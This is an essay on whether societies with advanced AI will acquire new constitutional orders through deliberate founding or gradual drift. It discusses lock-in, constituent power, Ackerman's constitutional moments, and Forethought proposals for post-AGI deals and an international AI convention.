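# Founding or Drift: How Societies with Advanced AI Might Acquire a New Constitutional Order

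## The question and the ideas it rests on

In *The Federalist 1* (1787), Alexander Hamilton asked whether societies can establish good government "from reflection and choice", or must always depend for their constitutions "on accident and force". The essay, published in a New York newspaper that October, opened a series urging Americans to adopt the draft United States Constitution. He thought it was up to Americans to settle the question.

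The same contrast applies to societies that have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do. Such societies may get new basic rules about who holds power through a founding, in which identifiable people publicly adopt a charter, such as a constitution or a treaty, meant to set those rules. Or they could get them through drift, as contracts, software defaults and control that nobody formally granted add up to an arrangement that no one adopted as a whole.

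Hamilton's distinction does not exactly match the one between founding and drift. Drift need not involve force, and people may reflect carefully on each contract along the way, but nobody chooses the combined result. Hamilton also did not expect reflection alone to guide a founding. He wrote that a choice guided only by the public good was "more ardently to be wished, than seriously to be expected", because the proposed Constitution affected too many private interests, including those of state officials who stood to lose power and pay.

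### AGI and the intelligence explosion

Researchers disagree about what counts as AGI. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities, weighted equally, including reasoning, working memory and the storage of new information. They leave out physical skills and warn that their score does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, use a more economic definition, which requires that it be possible to build AI that performs every task at least as well, and at least as cheaply, as any particular human.

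Cost matters a great deal for questions about power. Governments have always needed people to staff their offices and armies, and those people can refuse. Finnveden and colleagues point out that some coups happen because soldiers or security forces launch them or decline to stop them. If AGI systems that shared the regime's goals did those jobs, coups could no longer happen this way.

Whether AGI already exists is disputed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that there is no generally accepted test. The specialists Musser interviewed that month for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* disagreed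 by years about the timing of AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the arrival of large language models, while Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, finds that Astra still lacks a creative spark. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* reports that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years.

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress happen within months or years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue from growth rates that one is likely. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because efficiency gains let the same hardware do about ten times as much AI work and the hardware available for running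 AI grows about 2.5-fold. This growth barely affects total research effort while AI contributes little of it. But if AI effort comes to equal human effort and the trends hold, the total will be about thirteen times as large a year later. Results would not rise in proportion to effort in every field. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields such as particle physics and drug development, which depend on slow or expensive experiments.

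People and their institutions would not speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the technical change of the past century happening while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The convention that drafted the American Constitution opened in Philadelphia in May 1787, and in June 1788 the ninth state ratified the text, which was enough to bring it into force. At ten times the usual pace, nearly eleven years' worth of technical change would happen in those thirteen months. If politics did keep up, many foundings might happen in quick succession. In a twentieth century that ran ten times faster in every respect, thirty newly independent states and their written constitutions would appear within a single year.

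### Constitutional orders, written and unwritten

A constitutional order is the set of rules and practices, written or unwritten, that settle who may decide what in a society. For example, under the written US Constitution, the president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. In Britain, a bill needs the monarch's assent to become law, and the monarch is obliged to give it by an unwritten rule rather than by statute. No monarch has refused since 1708, and British politicians rely on this rule as confidently as Americans rely on the veto clause.

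A narrower definition would prejudge the question about AI. If only amendments and new constitutions counted as changes to the constitutional order, a company or an army's software could come to determine who decides what, and the order would by definition stay the same.

### Path dependence and lock-in

An outcome is path dependent if it depends on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. Suppose a new park has no paved paths. The first few people to cross it walk round a puddle and wear down the grass, and later visitors follow the worn line because it is the easiest route. The bend remains after the puddle dries up. If the park had opened in a dry week, the path would have been straight. People can still cut across the grass, so the path might shift over a few years. If the council then paves the bend and puts up railings, we can predict with far more confidence where people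 will walk in ten years.

Paving the path is a small-scale version of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of humanity's long-term future as locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities keeping a non-trivial probability. These are the probabilities that an imaginary, extremely well-informed observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, so lock-in could happen without any living person noticing. Human extinction would qualify, as would a moment after which every powerful actor holds values from a narrow range and is very unlikely ever to leave it.

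The definition does not require irreversibility, though many readers would expect it to. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used "lock-in" for cases in which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid "impossible" because its meaning depends on whose options one counts, and that is hard to decide when some of the actors are AI systems that people built to dislike certain changes. They acknowledge that their own definition does not distinguish a society that rashly freezes its first guess from one that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to.

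In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill accepts their definition and concludes that lock-in is just a large and predictable amount of path dependence. It has no sharp boundary because "notable" and "significant" have no exact threshold. Change can also continue after lock-in. For example, whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) might shape the very long run even if the dominant country's system of government later changed dramatically.

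### The hinge of history

The phrase "hinge of history" comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that we are living during it and that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if it acts wisely over the next few centuries. Parfit mostly asserted this. In *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*, MacAskill (2020) tries to make the idea precise. He measures how influential a time is by how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it for later. A hinge is then a time when resources spent on influencing the long-run future have unusually large effects.

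This measure depends partly on what people can know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the entire future of the human race but had no way of knowing it. The hunter-gatherer lived at what MacAskill calls a pivotal time but was not influential, because nobody in that position could have turned resources into expected good.

MacAskill doubted that the present is the hinge of history. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the prior chance that we are among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Even a much higher prior of one in a hundred million would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million to reach one in ten, and he saw only informal arguments. He also argued from the trend of improving knowledge and values. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who summoned storms and thought slavery natural, and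 would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it. We are probably in the same position relative to our successors. As evidence on the other side, he noted that humanity still lives on one planet and that its economy cannot keep growing at its current rate. At 2% a year for 10,000 years, output would reach 10^19 times today's world total for every atom in the galaxy. He concluded that the most influential people could plausibly live in the next few millennia, but that we have little reason to think they are us.

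The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks. Mogensen (2022), in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, objects that it assumes the vast future population whose existence Parfit thought was at stake. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions. The prior chance of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation, which Mogensen puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last, the prior is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000. That is still a small probability, but it is about thirteen orders of magnitude larger than one in a million trillion.

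MacAskill has since substantially changed his view on AI timelines as well. In an interview about the intelligence explosion, he told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* he expects the variance in the value of the future to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

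A constitutional settlement made after AGI would be a natural candidate for a hinge. It would determine who makes later decisions, so changing one clause could affect everything decided under it, and for a very long time if AGI could enforce the text. The people present would also know more than we do, which on MacAskill's argument from the trend makes them more influential. But if every powerful state were already pushing for its preferred text, extra effort might achieve little, however much depended on the result. Mogensen also shows that MacAskill never clearly distinguishes spending from investing, and work on a charter that leaves the large questions to later generations could count as either.

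The people involved are also poor judges of their own importance. MacAskill quotes Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to unify China because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages", as an example of how people overestimate the importance of the present. Hamilton, too, told his readers that the great question about government would be answered in their era. Li Si was not clearly wrong, though. The Qin dynasty fell about fifteen years after unification, but China had emperors until 1912.

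### Whether the decision has a date

Anyone who asks when the future is decided assumes that the deciding event can be dated. A founding has several possible dates, such as the day the delegates sign and the day the last necessary party ratifies, but drift may have none. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as something that happens at a particular time, yet they also describe a gradual process with no clear dividing point, in which a dominant group might secure its position for a few decades, use that time to secure it for a few centuries, and grow surer of its values along the way. MacAskill describes a similar process in which rulers who are secure for ten years use them to gain another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

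Suppose a well-informed observer gives each of four possible constitutional orders a 25% chance of lasting, and forty years later gives one of them 97%. If nearly all of that change came in a single month, the matter was decided that month. If the eventual winner gained just under two points every year, no year was more decisive than any other. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI evolves into a world government, which could happen suddenly or gradually. Historians might date the new order from the day the project began or from the day other governments found they could no longer refuse it, and nobody might record that second day.

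Even if a founding has a firm date, the outcome might be largely settled before then. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill suggests that the point of no return, after which a given group can no longer do much to change the outcome, could come well before the technology for lasting control exists. He gives as a possible example the American founders, who wrote liberal values into a constitution. Those values have survived in recognisable form for more than two centuries. If the United States reaches superintelligence first and the order that follows includes AGI-enforced institutions built on those values, the founders' decisions in 1787 will have helped to steer the long-run future.

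## What counts as a founding and what counts as drift

Hardly anyone doubts that the United States had a founding, though historians disagree about what the Philadelphia delegates achieved. The American case gives us four tests. First, a founding takes place within a bounded time; drafting and ratifying the US Constitution took about thirteen months. Second, it has identifiable authors, as the delegates were. Third, they adopt a text as fundamental, as the Constitution is in ranking above ordinary law. A text is fundamental if it settles who may make and enforce other rules, and if ordinary decisions cannot override it. Fourth, people generally recognise at the time what they are doing, as Americans did when they chose a constitution. The tests concern only the act itself, so a founding may be illegal, unfair or a failure.

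Drift is a lasting change in governing authority that happens without such an act. Orren and Skowronek (2011), in *Have We Abandoned a "Constitutional Perspective" on American Political Development?*, define political development as "a durable shift in governing authority", which they distinguish from the back-and-forth of everyday politics. An election that replaces one party with another does not shift authority in this sense, because the next election can reverse the result. But suppose a central bank follows an AI system's advice on interest rates for twenty years and loses the staff who could manage without it. Authority has then shifted, even though the bank's governors still have the legal power to decide. Sullivan points out that earlier scholars looked for particular transitions, such as the one from feudal to liberal law. Orren and Skowronek's definition does not assume that change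 has a direction.

Orren and Skowronek's definition covers both foundings and drift, so the four tests have to separate the two. In *Political Development* (2004) they describe development as a distinguishable event that researchers can establish empirically. Drift meets that standard only over a long enough interval. Someone who compares the central bank's first year using the system with its twentieth can see that authority moved, but can't say in which year. They also hold that shifts in authority, even revolutionary ones, are always partial. A founding therefore leaves much of the old order in place, and drift can continue alongside it.

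### Constituent power

People who write a constitution cannot take their authority from a text that does not exist yet. The classic answer is that they exercise constituent power, the authority to make a constitution, which is distinct from the powers officials hold under one. The French clergyman Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès set out this idea in his January 1789 pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?* (reprinted in Lembcke and Weber, *Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès*, 2014). The king had called the Estates-General, an assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners, and the three orders were quarrelling over how much weight each should have. Sieyès argued that the assembly could not settle the quarrel because its own composition was in dispute.

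He imagined a political society forming in three periods. In the first, isolated individuals wish to unite, and that alone makes them a nation. In the second, they deliberate together and act by a common will. In the third, they have become too numerous and scattered to do this easily, so they entrust part of their power to delegates. The delegates hold only the power the nation has given them and cannot change its limits. A constitution therefore binds the government but not the nation, which can change it at any time. The nation cannot bind itself by promising to leave the constitution alone, because it would be making that promise to itself and could always release itself from it.

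Sieyès wanted the nation to choose extraordinary representatives solely to draft a constitution, and for a limited time. France's 40,000 parishes would form districts of twenty to thirty parishes each, the districts would form provinces, and the provinces would send deputies to the capital. No existing procedure would bind these deputies. Sieyès did not want them to sit in the legislature they designed, because they might favor its interests over the nation's. In June 1789, without holding these elections, the deputies of the Third Estate, the commoners, declared themselves the National Assembly and then began writing a constitution.

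In drift, nobody exercises constituent power. Ministries, courts and companies act within the powers they already have, but together they end up changing the limits of those powers, which Sieyès thought no delegate had the authority to do. A charter for the whole world would raise a different difficulty. Sieyès could take it for granted that the French were a nation. By his reasoning, billions of people would become a nation as soon as they wished to unite, but it is hard to say what would show that they wished to.

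### Coups and constitutional moments

Sieyès's theory also suits usurpers, because if no procedure binds the nation, anyone who claims to act for it can set a constitution aside. In 1799 Sieyès himself conspired with Napoleon, whom, according to Lembcke and Weber, he saw as the guardian of the Revolution. A coup like theirs happens within a limited time and its leaders are usually known, but they need not adopt a fundamental text. Many keep the existing constitution and take over the offices it created. A coup can also lead to a founding, as in France, which had a new written constitution before the end of 1799.

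The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that the US Constitution can change without a coup or the amendment procedure in Article V. In his account, Americans mostly attend to their private lives, but now and then an event makes them debate basic principles and engage in what he calls higher lawmaking. emptywheel's *This Is Not a Constitutional Moment* (2026) quotes Ackerman's five phases of this process: signaling, proposing, triggering, ratifying and consolidating. His main examples of these constitutional moments are the adoption of the Constitution, Reconstruction after the Civil War, and the New Deal. During the New Deal, voters re-elected Franklin Roosevelt by a landslide in 1936, and the next year the Supreme Court began to uphold the kind of economic laws it had been striking down. The federal government gained lasting authority over the economy without a formal amendment.

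The New Deal happened quickly enough to count as bounded, and its leaders are easy to identify. But *The Puzzles and Possibilities of Article V* notes that Ackerman never suggests that higher lawmaking outside Article V adds words to the constitutional text. Recognition is also doubtful, because people must know they are engaged in higher lawmaking, as Law & Liberty's *Civil Rights and Constitutional Moments* objects, whereas American schools teach that only Article V can change the Constitution. Someone could have voted for Roosevelt in 1936 without knowing that the vote might help to change it. By the four tests, the New Deal falls between a founding and drift.

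Ackerman has also had trouble with the time limit. According to the law blog Balkinization (2014), he suggested that a constitutional moment must finish within about a decade, since longer episodes start to look like the slow shifts he assigns to normal politics. He later applied the theory to the civil rights revolution, which fits this limit badly. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, and the main civil rights statutes followed ten to fourteen years later.

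*AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a 2025 sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum by a user called atb, uses "constitutional moment" much more loosely, to mean "a moment in which we must renegotiate the fundamental structures that underpin society". These structures include norms about how to treat friends and colleagues as well as laws and political institutions. The author thinks AI creates such a moment because its effects could be broad and fast and could concentrate power. In a footnote, atb allows that the moment may be implicit and dispersed and may last for decades or even centuries, and warns that the word "constitutional" misleadingly suggests documents written by a political elite. The first settled communities may have gone through such a moment without recognising it.

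A constitutional moment in atb's sense can fail all four tests, so it could be either a founding or drift. The definition also concerns what a society needs to do, and people might badly need to renegotiate their basic rules but never do so. Contracts and software defaults could then settle the rules for them.

### Four kinds of gradual change

Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, distinguish four ways in which institutions change: displacement, layering, drift and conversion. To see the differences, suppose a law requires the government to get a legislative committee's approval for any purchase above $1 million.

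In displacement, new rules replace old ones. This can happen abruptly, as in a revolution, or slowly, as people leave an old institution for a rival. In the invented case, the legislature might let ministries use an AI auditor instead of the committee. The auditor answers within a minute, and one ministry after another switches to it. Eventually the legislature abolishes the committee because it has nothing left to do.

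Layering adds new rules to the old ones. The committee might keep its vote while a new rule requires an AI risk assessment before each purchase. A few years later the legislature bars the committee from considering any purchase that fails the assessment, and then lets purchases with the highest scores go ahead unless the committee objects within an hour. Each addition is small, but by the end the committee decides very little.

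Drift, as Mahoney and Thelen use the term, happens when circumstances change and nobody updates the rules. Suppose a ministry needs a vote to spend more than a certain threshold. AI might cut the price of a nationwide surveillance system from $50 million to $500,000, and if nobody lowers the threshold, the ministry can then buy one without a vote. Their own example is Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which held on to power partly by neglecting to give the growing cities more seats in parliament.

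Conversion also leaves a rule's wording unchanged, but people deliberately use the rule for a new purpose. The committee's chair might decide that "approve" in the law covers approval by an AI system trained on the members' past votes. The members would then stop meeting, and whoever trains the system would decide what the government buys.

Mahoney and Thelen's "drift" is much narrower than drift as defined here. All four invented changes would count as drift in this broader sense if they lasted, even those that involved new statutes, because nobody adopted any of them as a constitutional act. Displacement would be a founding only if people replaced the old rules with a charter in a bounded and publicly recognised act.

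Mahoney and Thelen argue that the kind of change to expect depends partly on how easily defenders of the status quo can block it. Where they have strong vetoes, the rules are hard to replace or reinterpret, so layering or neglect is more likely. Vetoes do little to prevent neglect, because stopping it requires action. A minister who liked being able to buy surveillance systems without a vote, for example, would only have to block the bill that lowered the threshold. This gives some reason to expect more drift under constitutions that are hard to amend.

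### Three hard cases

The Philadelphia convention passes the four tests even if it was illegal. Congress had endorsed a meeting for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the thirteen states. The delegates instead replaced the Articles and required only nine states to ratify the new constitution. Klarman (2011), in *The Founding Revisited*, calls the convention illegal because the Articles required amendments to come from Congress and have the consent of all thirteen states. Natelson (2022) replies that Virginia, not Congress, called the convention, and that the states gave the delegates enough authority to recommend a new constitution.

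Whoever is right about the mandate, the delegates only proposed a constitution. Voters in most states then elected special conventions to accept or reject it. These conventions were closer than the Philadelphia meeting to the extraordinary representatives that Sieyès wanted. People also knew that they were deciding on a new constitution. Six weeks after the delegates signed, the first *Federalist* essay opened by asking New Yorkers to deliberate on it.

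The end of this founding is harder to date. Rhode Island sent no delegates and ratified only in May 1790, more than a year after the new government began work. The First Congress proposed the Bill of Rights, which many Americans now regard as the heart of the Constitution. Dionne (2026), in *E Pluribus Unum*, argues that anything new in the Philadelphia delegates' work must therefore lie in their plan of union.

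A treaty that everyone signs and then ignores is a failed founding. Suppose forty governments sign a treaty creating an agency that must approve every large AI training run, but none of them ever submits one for approval. The treaty has a date, known authors and a fundamental text, and the signing is public. It counts as a founding because the signatories meant the text to set the constitutional order, but it fails because authority over training runs remains where it was.

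But declaring the failure final after a few years would be risky. Mahoney and Thelen treat compliance as varying over time, and describe how the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964 with deliberately weak powers. Its officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law so broadly that the law grew into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. If officials at the AI agency did something similar, authority would shift years after the signing. A historian would then have to credit both the founding that created the agency and the drift that gave it power.

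The reverse can also happen, when a company publishes a policy as ordinary business and everyone comes to obey it. Companies have governed people before. *Company Rule* (Atal 2021) discusses corporations that provide public services, keep order and control residents' lives, from colonial trading companies to present-day company towns. Suppose nearly every defence ministry comes to depend on one company's AI, and the company's usage policy forbids it to help plan attacks on other countries. After some years, those governments can no longer start a war without the company's permission. This is drift because, although the policy has a date and authors, the lawyers who drafted it thought they were writing product terms, and newspapers reported it as business news. The company can also rewrite the policy in an afternoon, so whoever controls the wording holds the authority.

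The people involved may understand the stakes long before the public does. *The Enlightened Absolutists* quotes a 2017 email to Elon Musk from Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who had founded OpenAI with him and others. They warned him against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". They were arguing in private about who would control a company, but if OpenAI's systems ever came to run much of the world, their argument would look in retrospect like a constitutional debate that the public had no part in.

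### Degrees, and the test that matters most for dating

Founding and drift differ by degree, because an event can partly meet each of the tests. Thirteen months is clearly a bounded time and a century is not, but there is no obvious cutoff between them. A text can also become fundamental long after its adoption. In 1950 Israel's parliament decided to write a constitution one chapter at a time, with each chapter called a Basic Law. It passed the first in 1958, and there are now more than a dozen. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that the Basic Laws have constitutional status. Israel therefore has a text with identifiable authors that the courts recognise as fundamental, but no identifiable founding date.

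Of the four tests, bounded time is the most important for dating a decisive moment. A coup can settle who rules in a single night without any text, and historians can date a secret agreement once the archives open. An even, gradual shift has no such moment, even if its authors are famous or its text is solemn. But the test has to apply to the shift in authority, not to the ceremony. The governments in the invented treaty signed it on a definite day but didn't decide anything that day.

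General recognition matters next, because it allows people to debate a new constitutional order before it is settled. New Yorkers in October 1787 knew they had a constitution to accept or reject, and they could argue about it before their state's convention voted the following July. People living through a sudden shift that nobody recognised would have no such chance, even if historians could later date it to the week.

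## The case for expecting an explicit founding

Few people have argued outright that advanced AI will lead to a founding. Most of the relevant authors argue that one would be good, or work out how it might go. The case drawn from their work runs roughly as follows. AI changes society faster than existing rules can adapt, weakens the dispersed power those rules depend on, and quickly raises many questions that no rules cover. Rival powers gain by settling these questions before they know who will come out ahead, and if they choose a triggering event in advance, they will have an occasion to do so.

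### Rules that depend on people

Existing constitutions rest on the assumption that rulers need people, who can refuse orders and whose work generates most tax revenue. If AGI did their jobs, the written rules could lose much of their force without changing. For example, a court ruling against the government would achieve little if the government controlled the machines that enforce it.

The speed of AI adoption adds to the strain. Companies had to rebuild their factories to switch from steam to electricity, but people can start using a new AI system the day it is released. Legislatures may then face new problems faster than they can pass laws about them, and rewriting the basic rules all at once may start to look like the only way to catch up.

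But societies often get the new rules they need without a founding. Britain went through the Industrial Revolution without a constitutional convention, and extended the vote through ordinary statutes in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The argument about dispersed power is also partly self-defeating. The barons who forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 had castles and armed men. If AI takes away ordinary people's leverage, those with the most reason to want a charter will lose the means of getting one. This part of the case therefore works best for a limited period, when people can see that they are losing their leverage but still have some.

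### Many open questions at once

Some decisions after AGI would fall largely outside existing rules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that many such decisions will arrive in rapid succession and be hard to reverse. One is how to allocate resources beyond Earth. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over the Moon or the planets but does not clearly settle who may own what a company extracts there. Others concern the control of automated armies and the status of digital beings, meaning AI systems whose interests might matter morally. In a research note for Forethought, MacAskill adds decisions about less familiar resources, such as the deuterium in seawater, a fuel for fusion power, and the ocean surface, which could hold solar panels.

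He would rather settle these matters together than at separate conferences, because they will become urgent at about the same time and they interact. Suppose one treaty gives every person an equal share of the solar energy collected in space, and another recognises digital beings as persons. A company that can copy a digital mind a billion times could then claim a billion shares. Separate groups of negotiators might not notice the problem until both treaties were in force.

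Past treaties give less support to bundling. MacAskill answers the charge that the League of Nations and the United Nations have been toothless by pointing to more specific agreements that worked better. Three of them, on nuclear proliferation, the ozone layer and chemical weapons, each dealt with one problem. The fourth, which set up the World Trade Organization, bundled many subjects, but governments took more than seven years to negotiate it. If many questions arise at once, governments may sign many treaties, at different times and with different partners. Together, these could change who decides what without any single text that people would recognise as a charter.

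### Bargaining before the winner is known

A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a contract while neither knows whether lightning will strike the house. After it strikes, the insurer has no reason to sell the policy. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse, applies this reasoning to the United States and China.

Suppose two parties each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take almost everything, and will end up with 10,000 units while the other has 1. Both put the odds at fifty-fifty. Moorhouse assumes that each values resources by order of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and r units are worth log₁₀(r). Winning is then worth 4 and losing is worth 0, so the gamble is worth 2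 on average, the same as 100 guaranteed units. A deal that gives each side 5,000 units is worth about 3.7 to each. Since each would accept anything above 100, they have 9,800 units of surplus to bargain over.

If the United States would win with probability p, it needs at least 10^(4p) units to prefer a deal, and China needs at least 10^(4(1−p)). The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
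|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

An even split suits both sides as long as the American chance lies between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range they can still make a deal, but an increasingly lopsided one.

Waiting shrinks the surplus on average, even when one side is ahead. Suppose the United States has a 70% chance of winning the race today, and next year's news will move that to either 50% or 90%, with equal probability. The surplus is about 9,350 now and will average about 7,900 next year, even though the race may well become closer. The stronger side may still want to hold out, because delay improves its bargaining position relative to its rival's. Moorhouse replies that the weaker side can offer the stronger side a larger share for signing now, which leaves both better off than waiting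 would.

This result depends heavily on what the leaders value. If they cared equally about every extra unit, the fifty-fifty gamble would be worth slightly more than 5,000 units to each of them, and no division of 10,000 could satisfy both. A ruler who wants the whole world to live under one doctrine might think this way. Moorhouse also assumes that the two sides agree about the odds, but they can still reach a bargain when both are quite overconfident. If each side gave itself a 90% chance, each would need about 3,980 units, and an even split would still satisfy both. If each gave itself a 95% chance, each would need about 6,310, and no split would satisfy both.

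The promise is harder to keep than to make, because a power that becomes confident it could take everything has a strong motive to break it and little need to worry about sanctions or its reputation. Moorhouse considers several remedies. The two powers could grow in step, watching each other and retaliating against small violations, much as nuclear arms treaties relied on satellites and inspections. They could assign retaliation to AI systems designed to carry it out even when their own government would rather not. They could also build a joint military force, run by AI systems that both had helped to design. But one side might secretly develop the technology it needs to break away, and officials might find all these arrangements too strange and untested to rely on. Moorhouse is unsure whether such a deal is possible, though "more hopeful than not". A reader of the newsletter version, Forethought's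 *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that stronger parties have often broken deals they made earlier.

Even an enforceable deal could be bad if people sign it before they understand what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation, sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Moorhouse therefore proposes safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to pass a test of understanding before signing, and might be allowed to stake no more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. The parties could also agree to void a deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, finds that it was badly conceived given what they knew at the time. Restrictions could stop the winners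 from spending their gains on weapons.

Moorhouse suggests expiry dates for deals between great powers. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. An expiry date limits the damage from a bad agreement, but, as with any renewable charter, it also gives both sides a reason to race for a stronger position before the next negotiation.

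A bargain like this might not be a founding. Two governments could make it in secret, and then nobody else would recognise it as a constitutional act. In the simple model, the two powers also divide everything between themselves, so the rest of the world would have to live under an agreement it had no part in.

### A trigger fixed in advance

MacAskill's note proposes an international convention on governing the intelligence explosion as the occasion for an agreement. Its planners would first define a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed it, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and economic indicators. MacAskill wants the threshold to come early enough that AI does not yet pose a serious risk of taking over and no country is far more powerful than all the others. Rivals could then still make credible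 threats, such as stealing the leader's AI models or refusing to supply essential equipment. But he also wants it to come late enough for politicians to see that the explosion is near and for delegates to have good AI help with their deliberations.

The United States would commit in advance to pausing frontier AI development for one month once AI reached the threshold, and would host the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused as well and refrained from aggression such as stealing model weights, the files that make up a trained AI system. MacAskill is thinking mainly of China and some European countries. Their delegates would provide input, but he expects the United States would still make the decisions, because a plan that gave other countries more power would be much less politically feasible. He compares this to the founding of the United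 Nations, where membership was partly a reward for opposing the Axis powers and the United States wrote almost all of the charter.

The delegates would draft a series of treaties. These might restrict further AI development, or settle whether many actors or only a few should control superintelligence. They might also cover new weapons, space resources, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. If a month was too short, the delegates could extend the convention or agree to postpone certain irreversible steps, such as claiming resources in space.

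Such a convention would take place in public, over a limited period, and with identifiable authors. The treaties it produced could be fundamental if they settled who commands automated armies and who enforces that rule, but not if they only covered solar panels at sea.

MacAskill argues that the United States would have reasons to pause even if it were ahead and might take all the power by carrying on. A pause would make other countries less likely to steal its models, interrupt its supplies or attack first. He also thinks that political leaders will be uneasy about an explosion that could undermine their own position, and that they do not act purely from national self-interest. How much a month's pause would set the country back depends on the size of its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,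 put the American lead over the nearest Chinese company at around six months. That is longer than the pause, but MacAskill concedes that a month might be too much to ask of a country only a few months ahead.

Events in September 2026 weaken the objection somewhat. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. But OpenAI's Sam Altman added that slowing down does not mean stopping, and the companies' proposals depend on their rivals joining in. MacAskill's plan also needs the US government to commit, and President Trump was resisting even a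 coordinated slowdown.

Another objection is that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the treaties. MacAskill suggests that it might comply anyway, or that the negotiators could add guarantees, such as a rule that all further AI development must go through an international collaboration. The first reply relies on goodwill, and the second has the same problem as Moorhouse's bargain, since a country that can break a treaty without consequence can also leave the collaboration.

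The plan also suits only a certain pace of change. If AI went from the threshold to superintelligence in days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could cope. MacAskill's best guess is an explosion that builds over months or a few years. He thinks the very fast case is very unlikely, and suggests that the pause could begin as soon as AI crossed the threshold if governments agreed to it in advance. In the slow case, he sees no significant harm in holding the convention anyway.

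A reader of the note pointed out that the explosion might never come, a possibility this reply does not fully address. Governments might neglect gradually building dangers while they wait for it, or the panel might announce an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. The reader also pointed out that some countries might promise large concessions because they expected never to have to deliver them. This would make the plan easier to sign, but the convention would begin with countries trying to get out of their promises. The panel's task would be hard in any case, because specialists already disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, and about whether it already has.

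One of MacAskill's arguments for the plan is that it turns a gradual process, in which AI and technology progressively accelerate, into a "step-change", which would make it easier for politicians to act and for civil society to rally. By his account, then, the process is gradual unless someone intervenes, and the convention would give it a definite date. This is a good reason to want the convention, but also a reason to doubt that anything like it will happen by default.

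MacAskill also considers the objection that advocacy is pointless because leaders who see the explosion coming will act anyway and those who don't will never agree to pause. He replies that advocates can make leaders much more likely to see it coming. Yet the note is part of a line of research that he does not currently plan to pursue. The summary in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) calls the plan potentially feasible if governments can agree quickly enough, but leaves it unclear whether enforcement would work in practice.

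### What has brought foundings about

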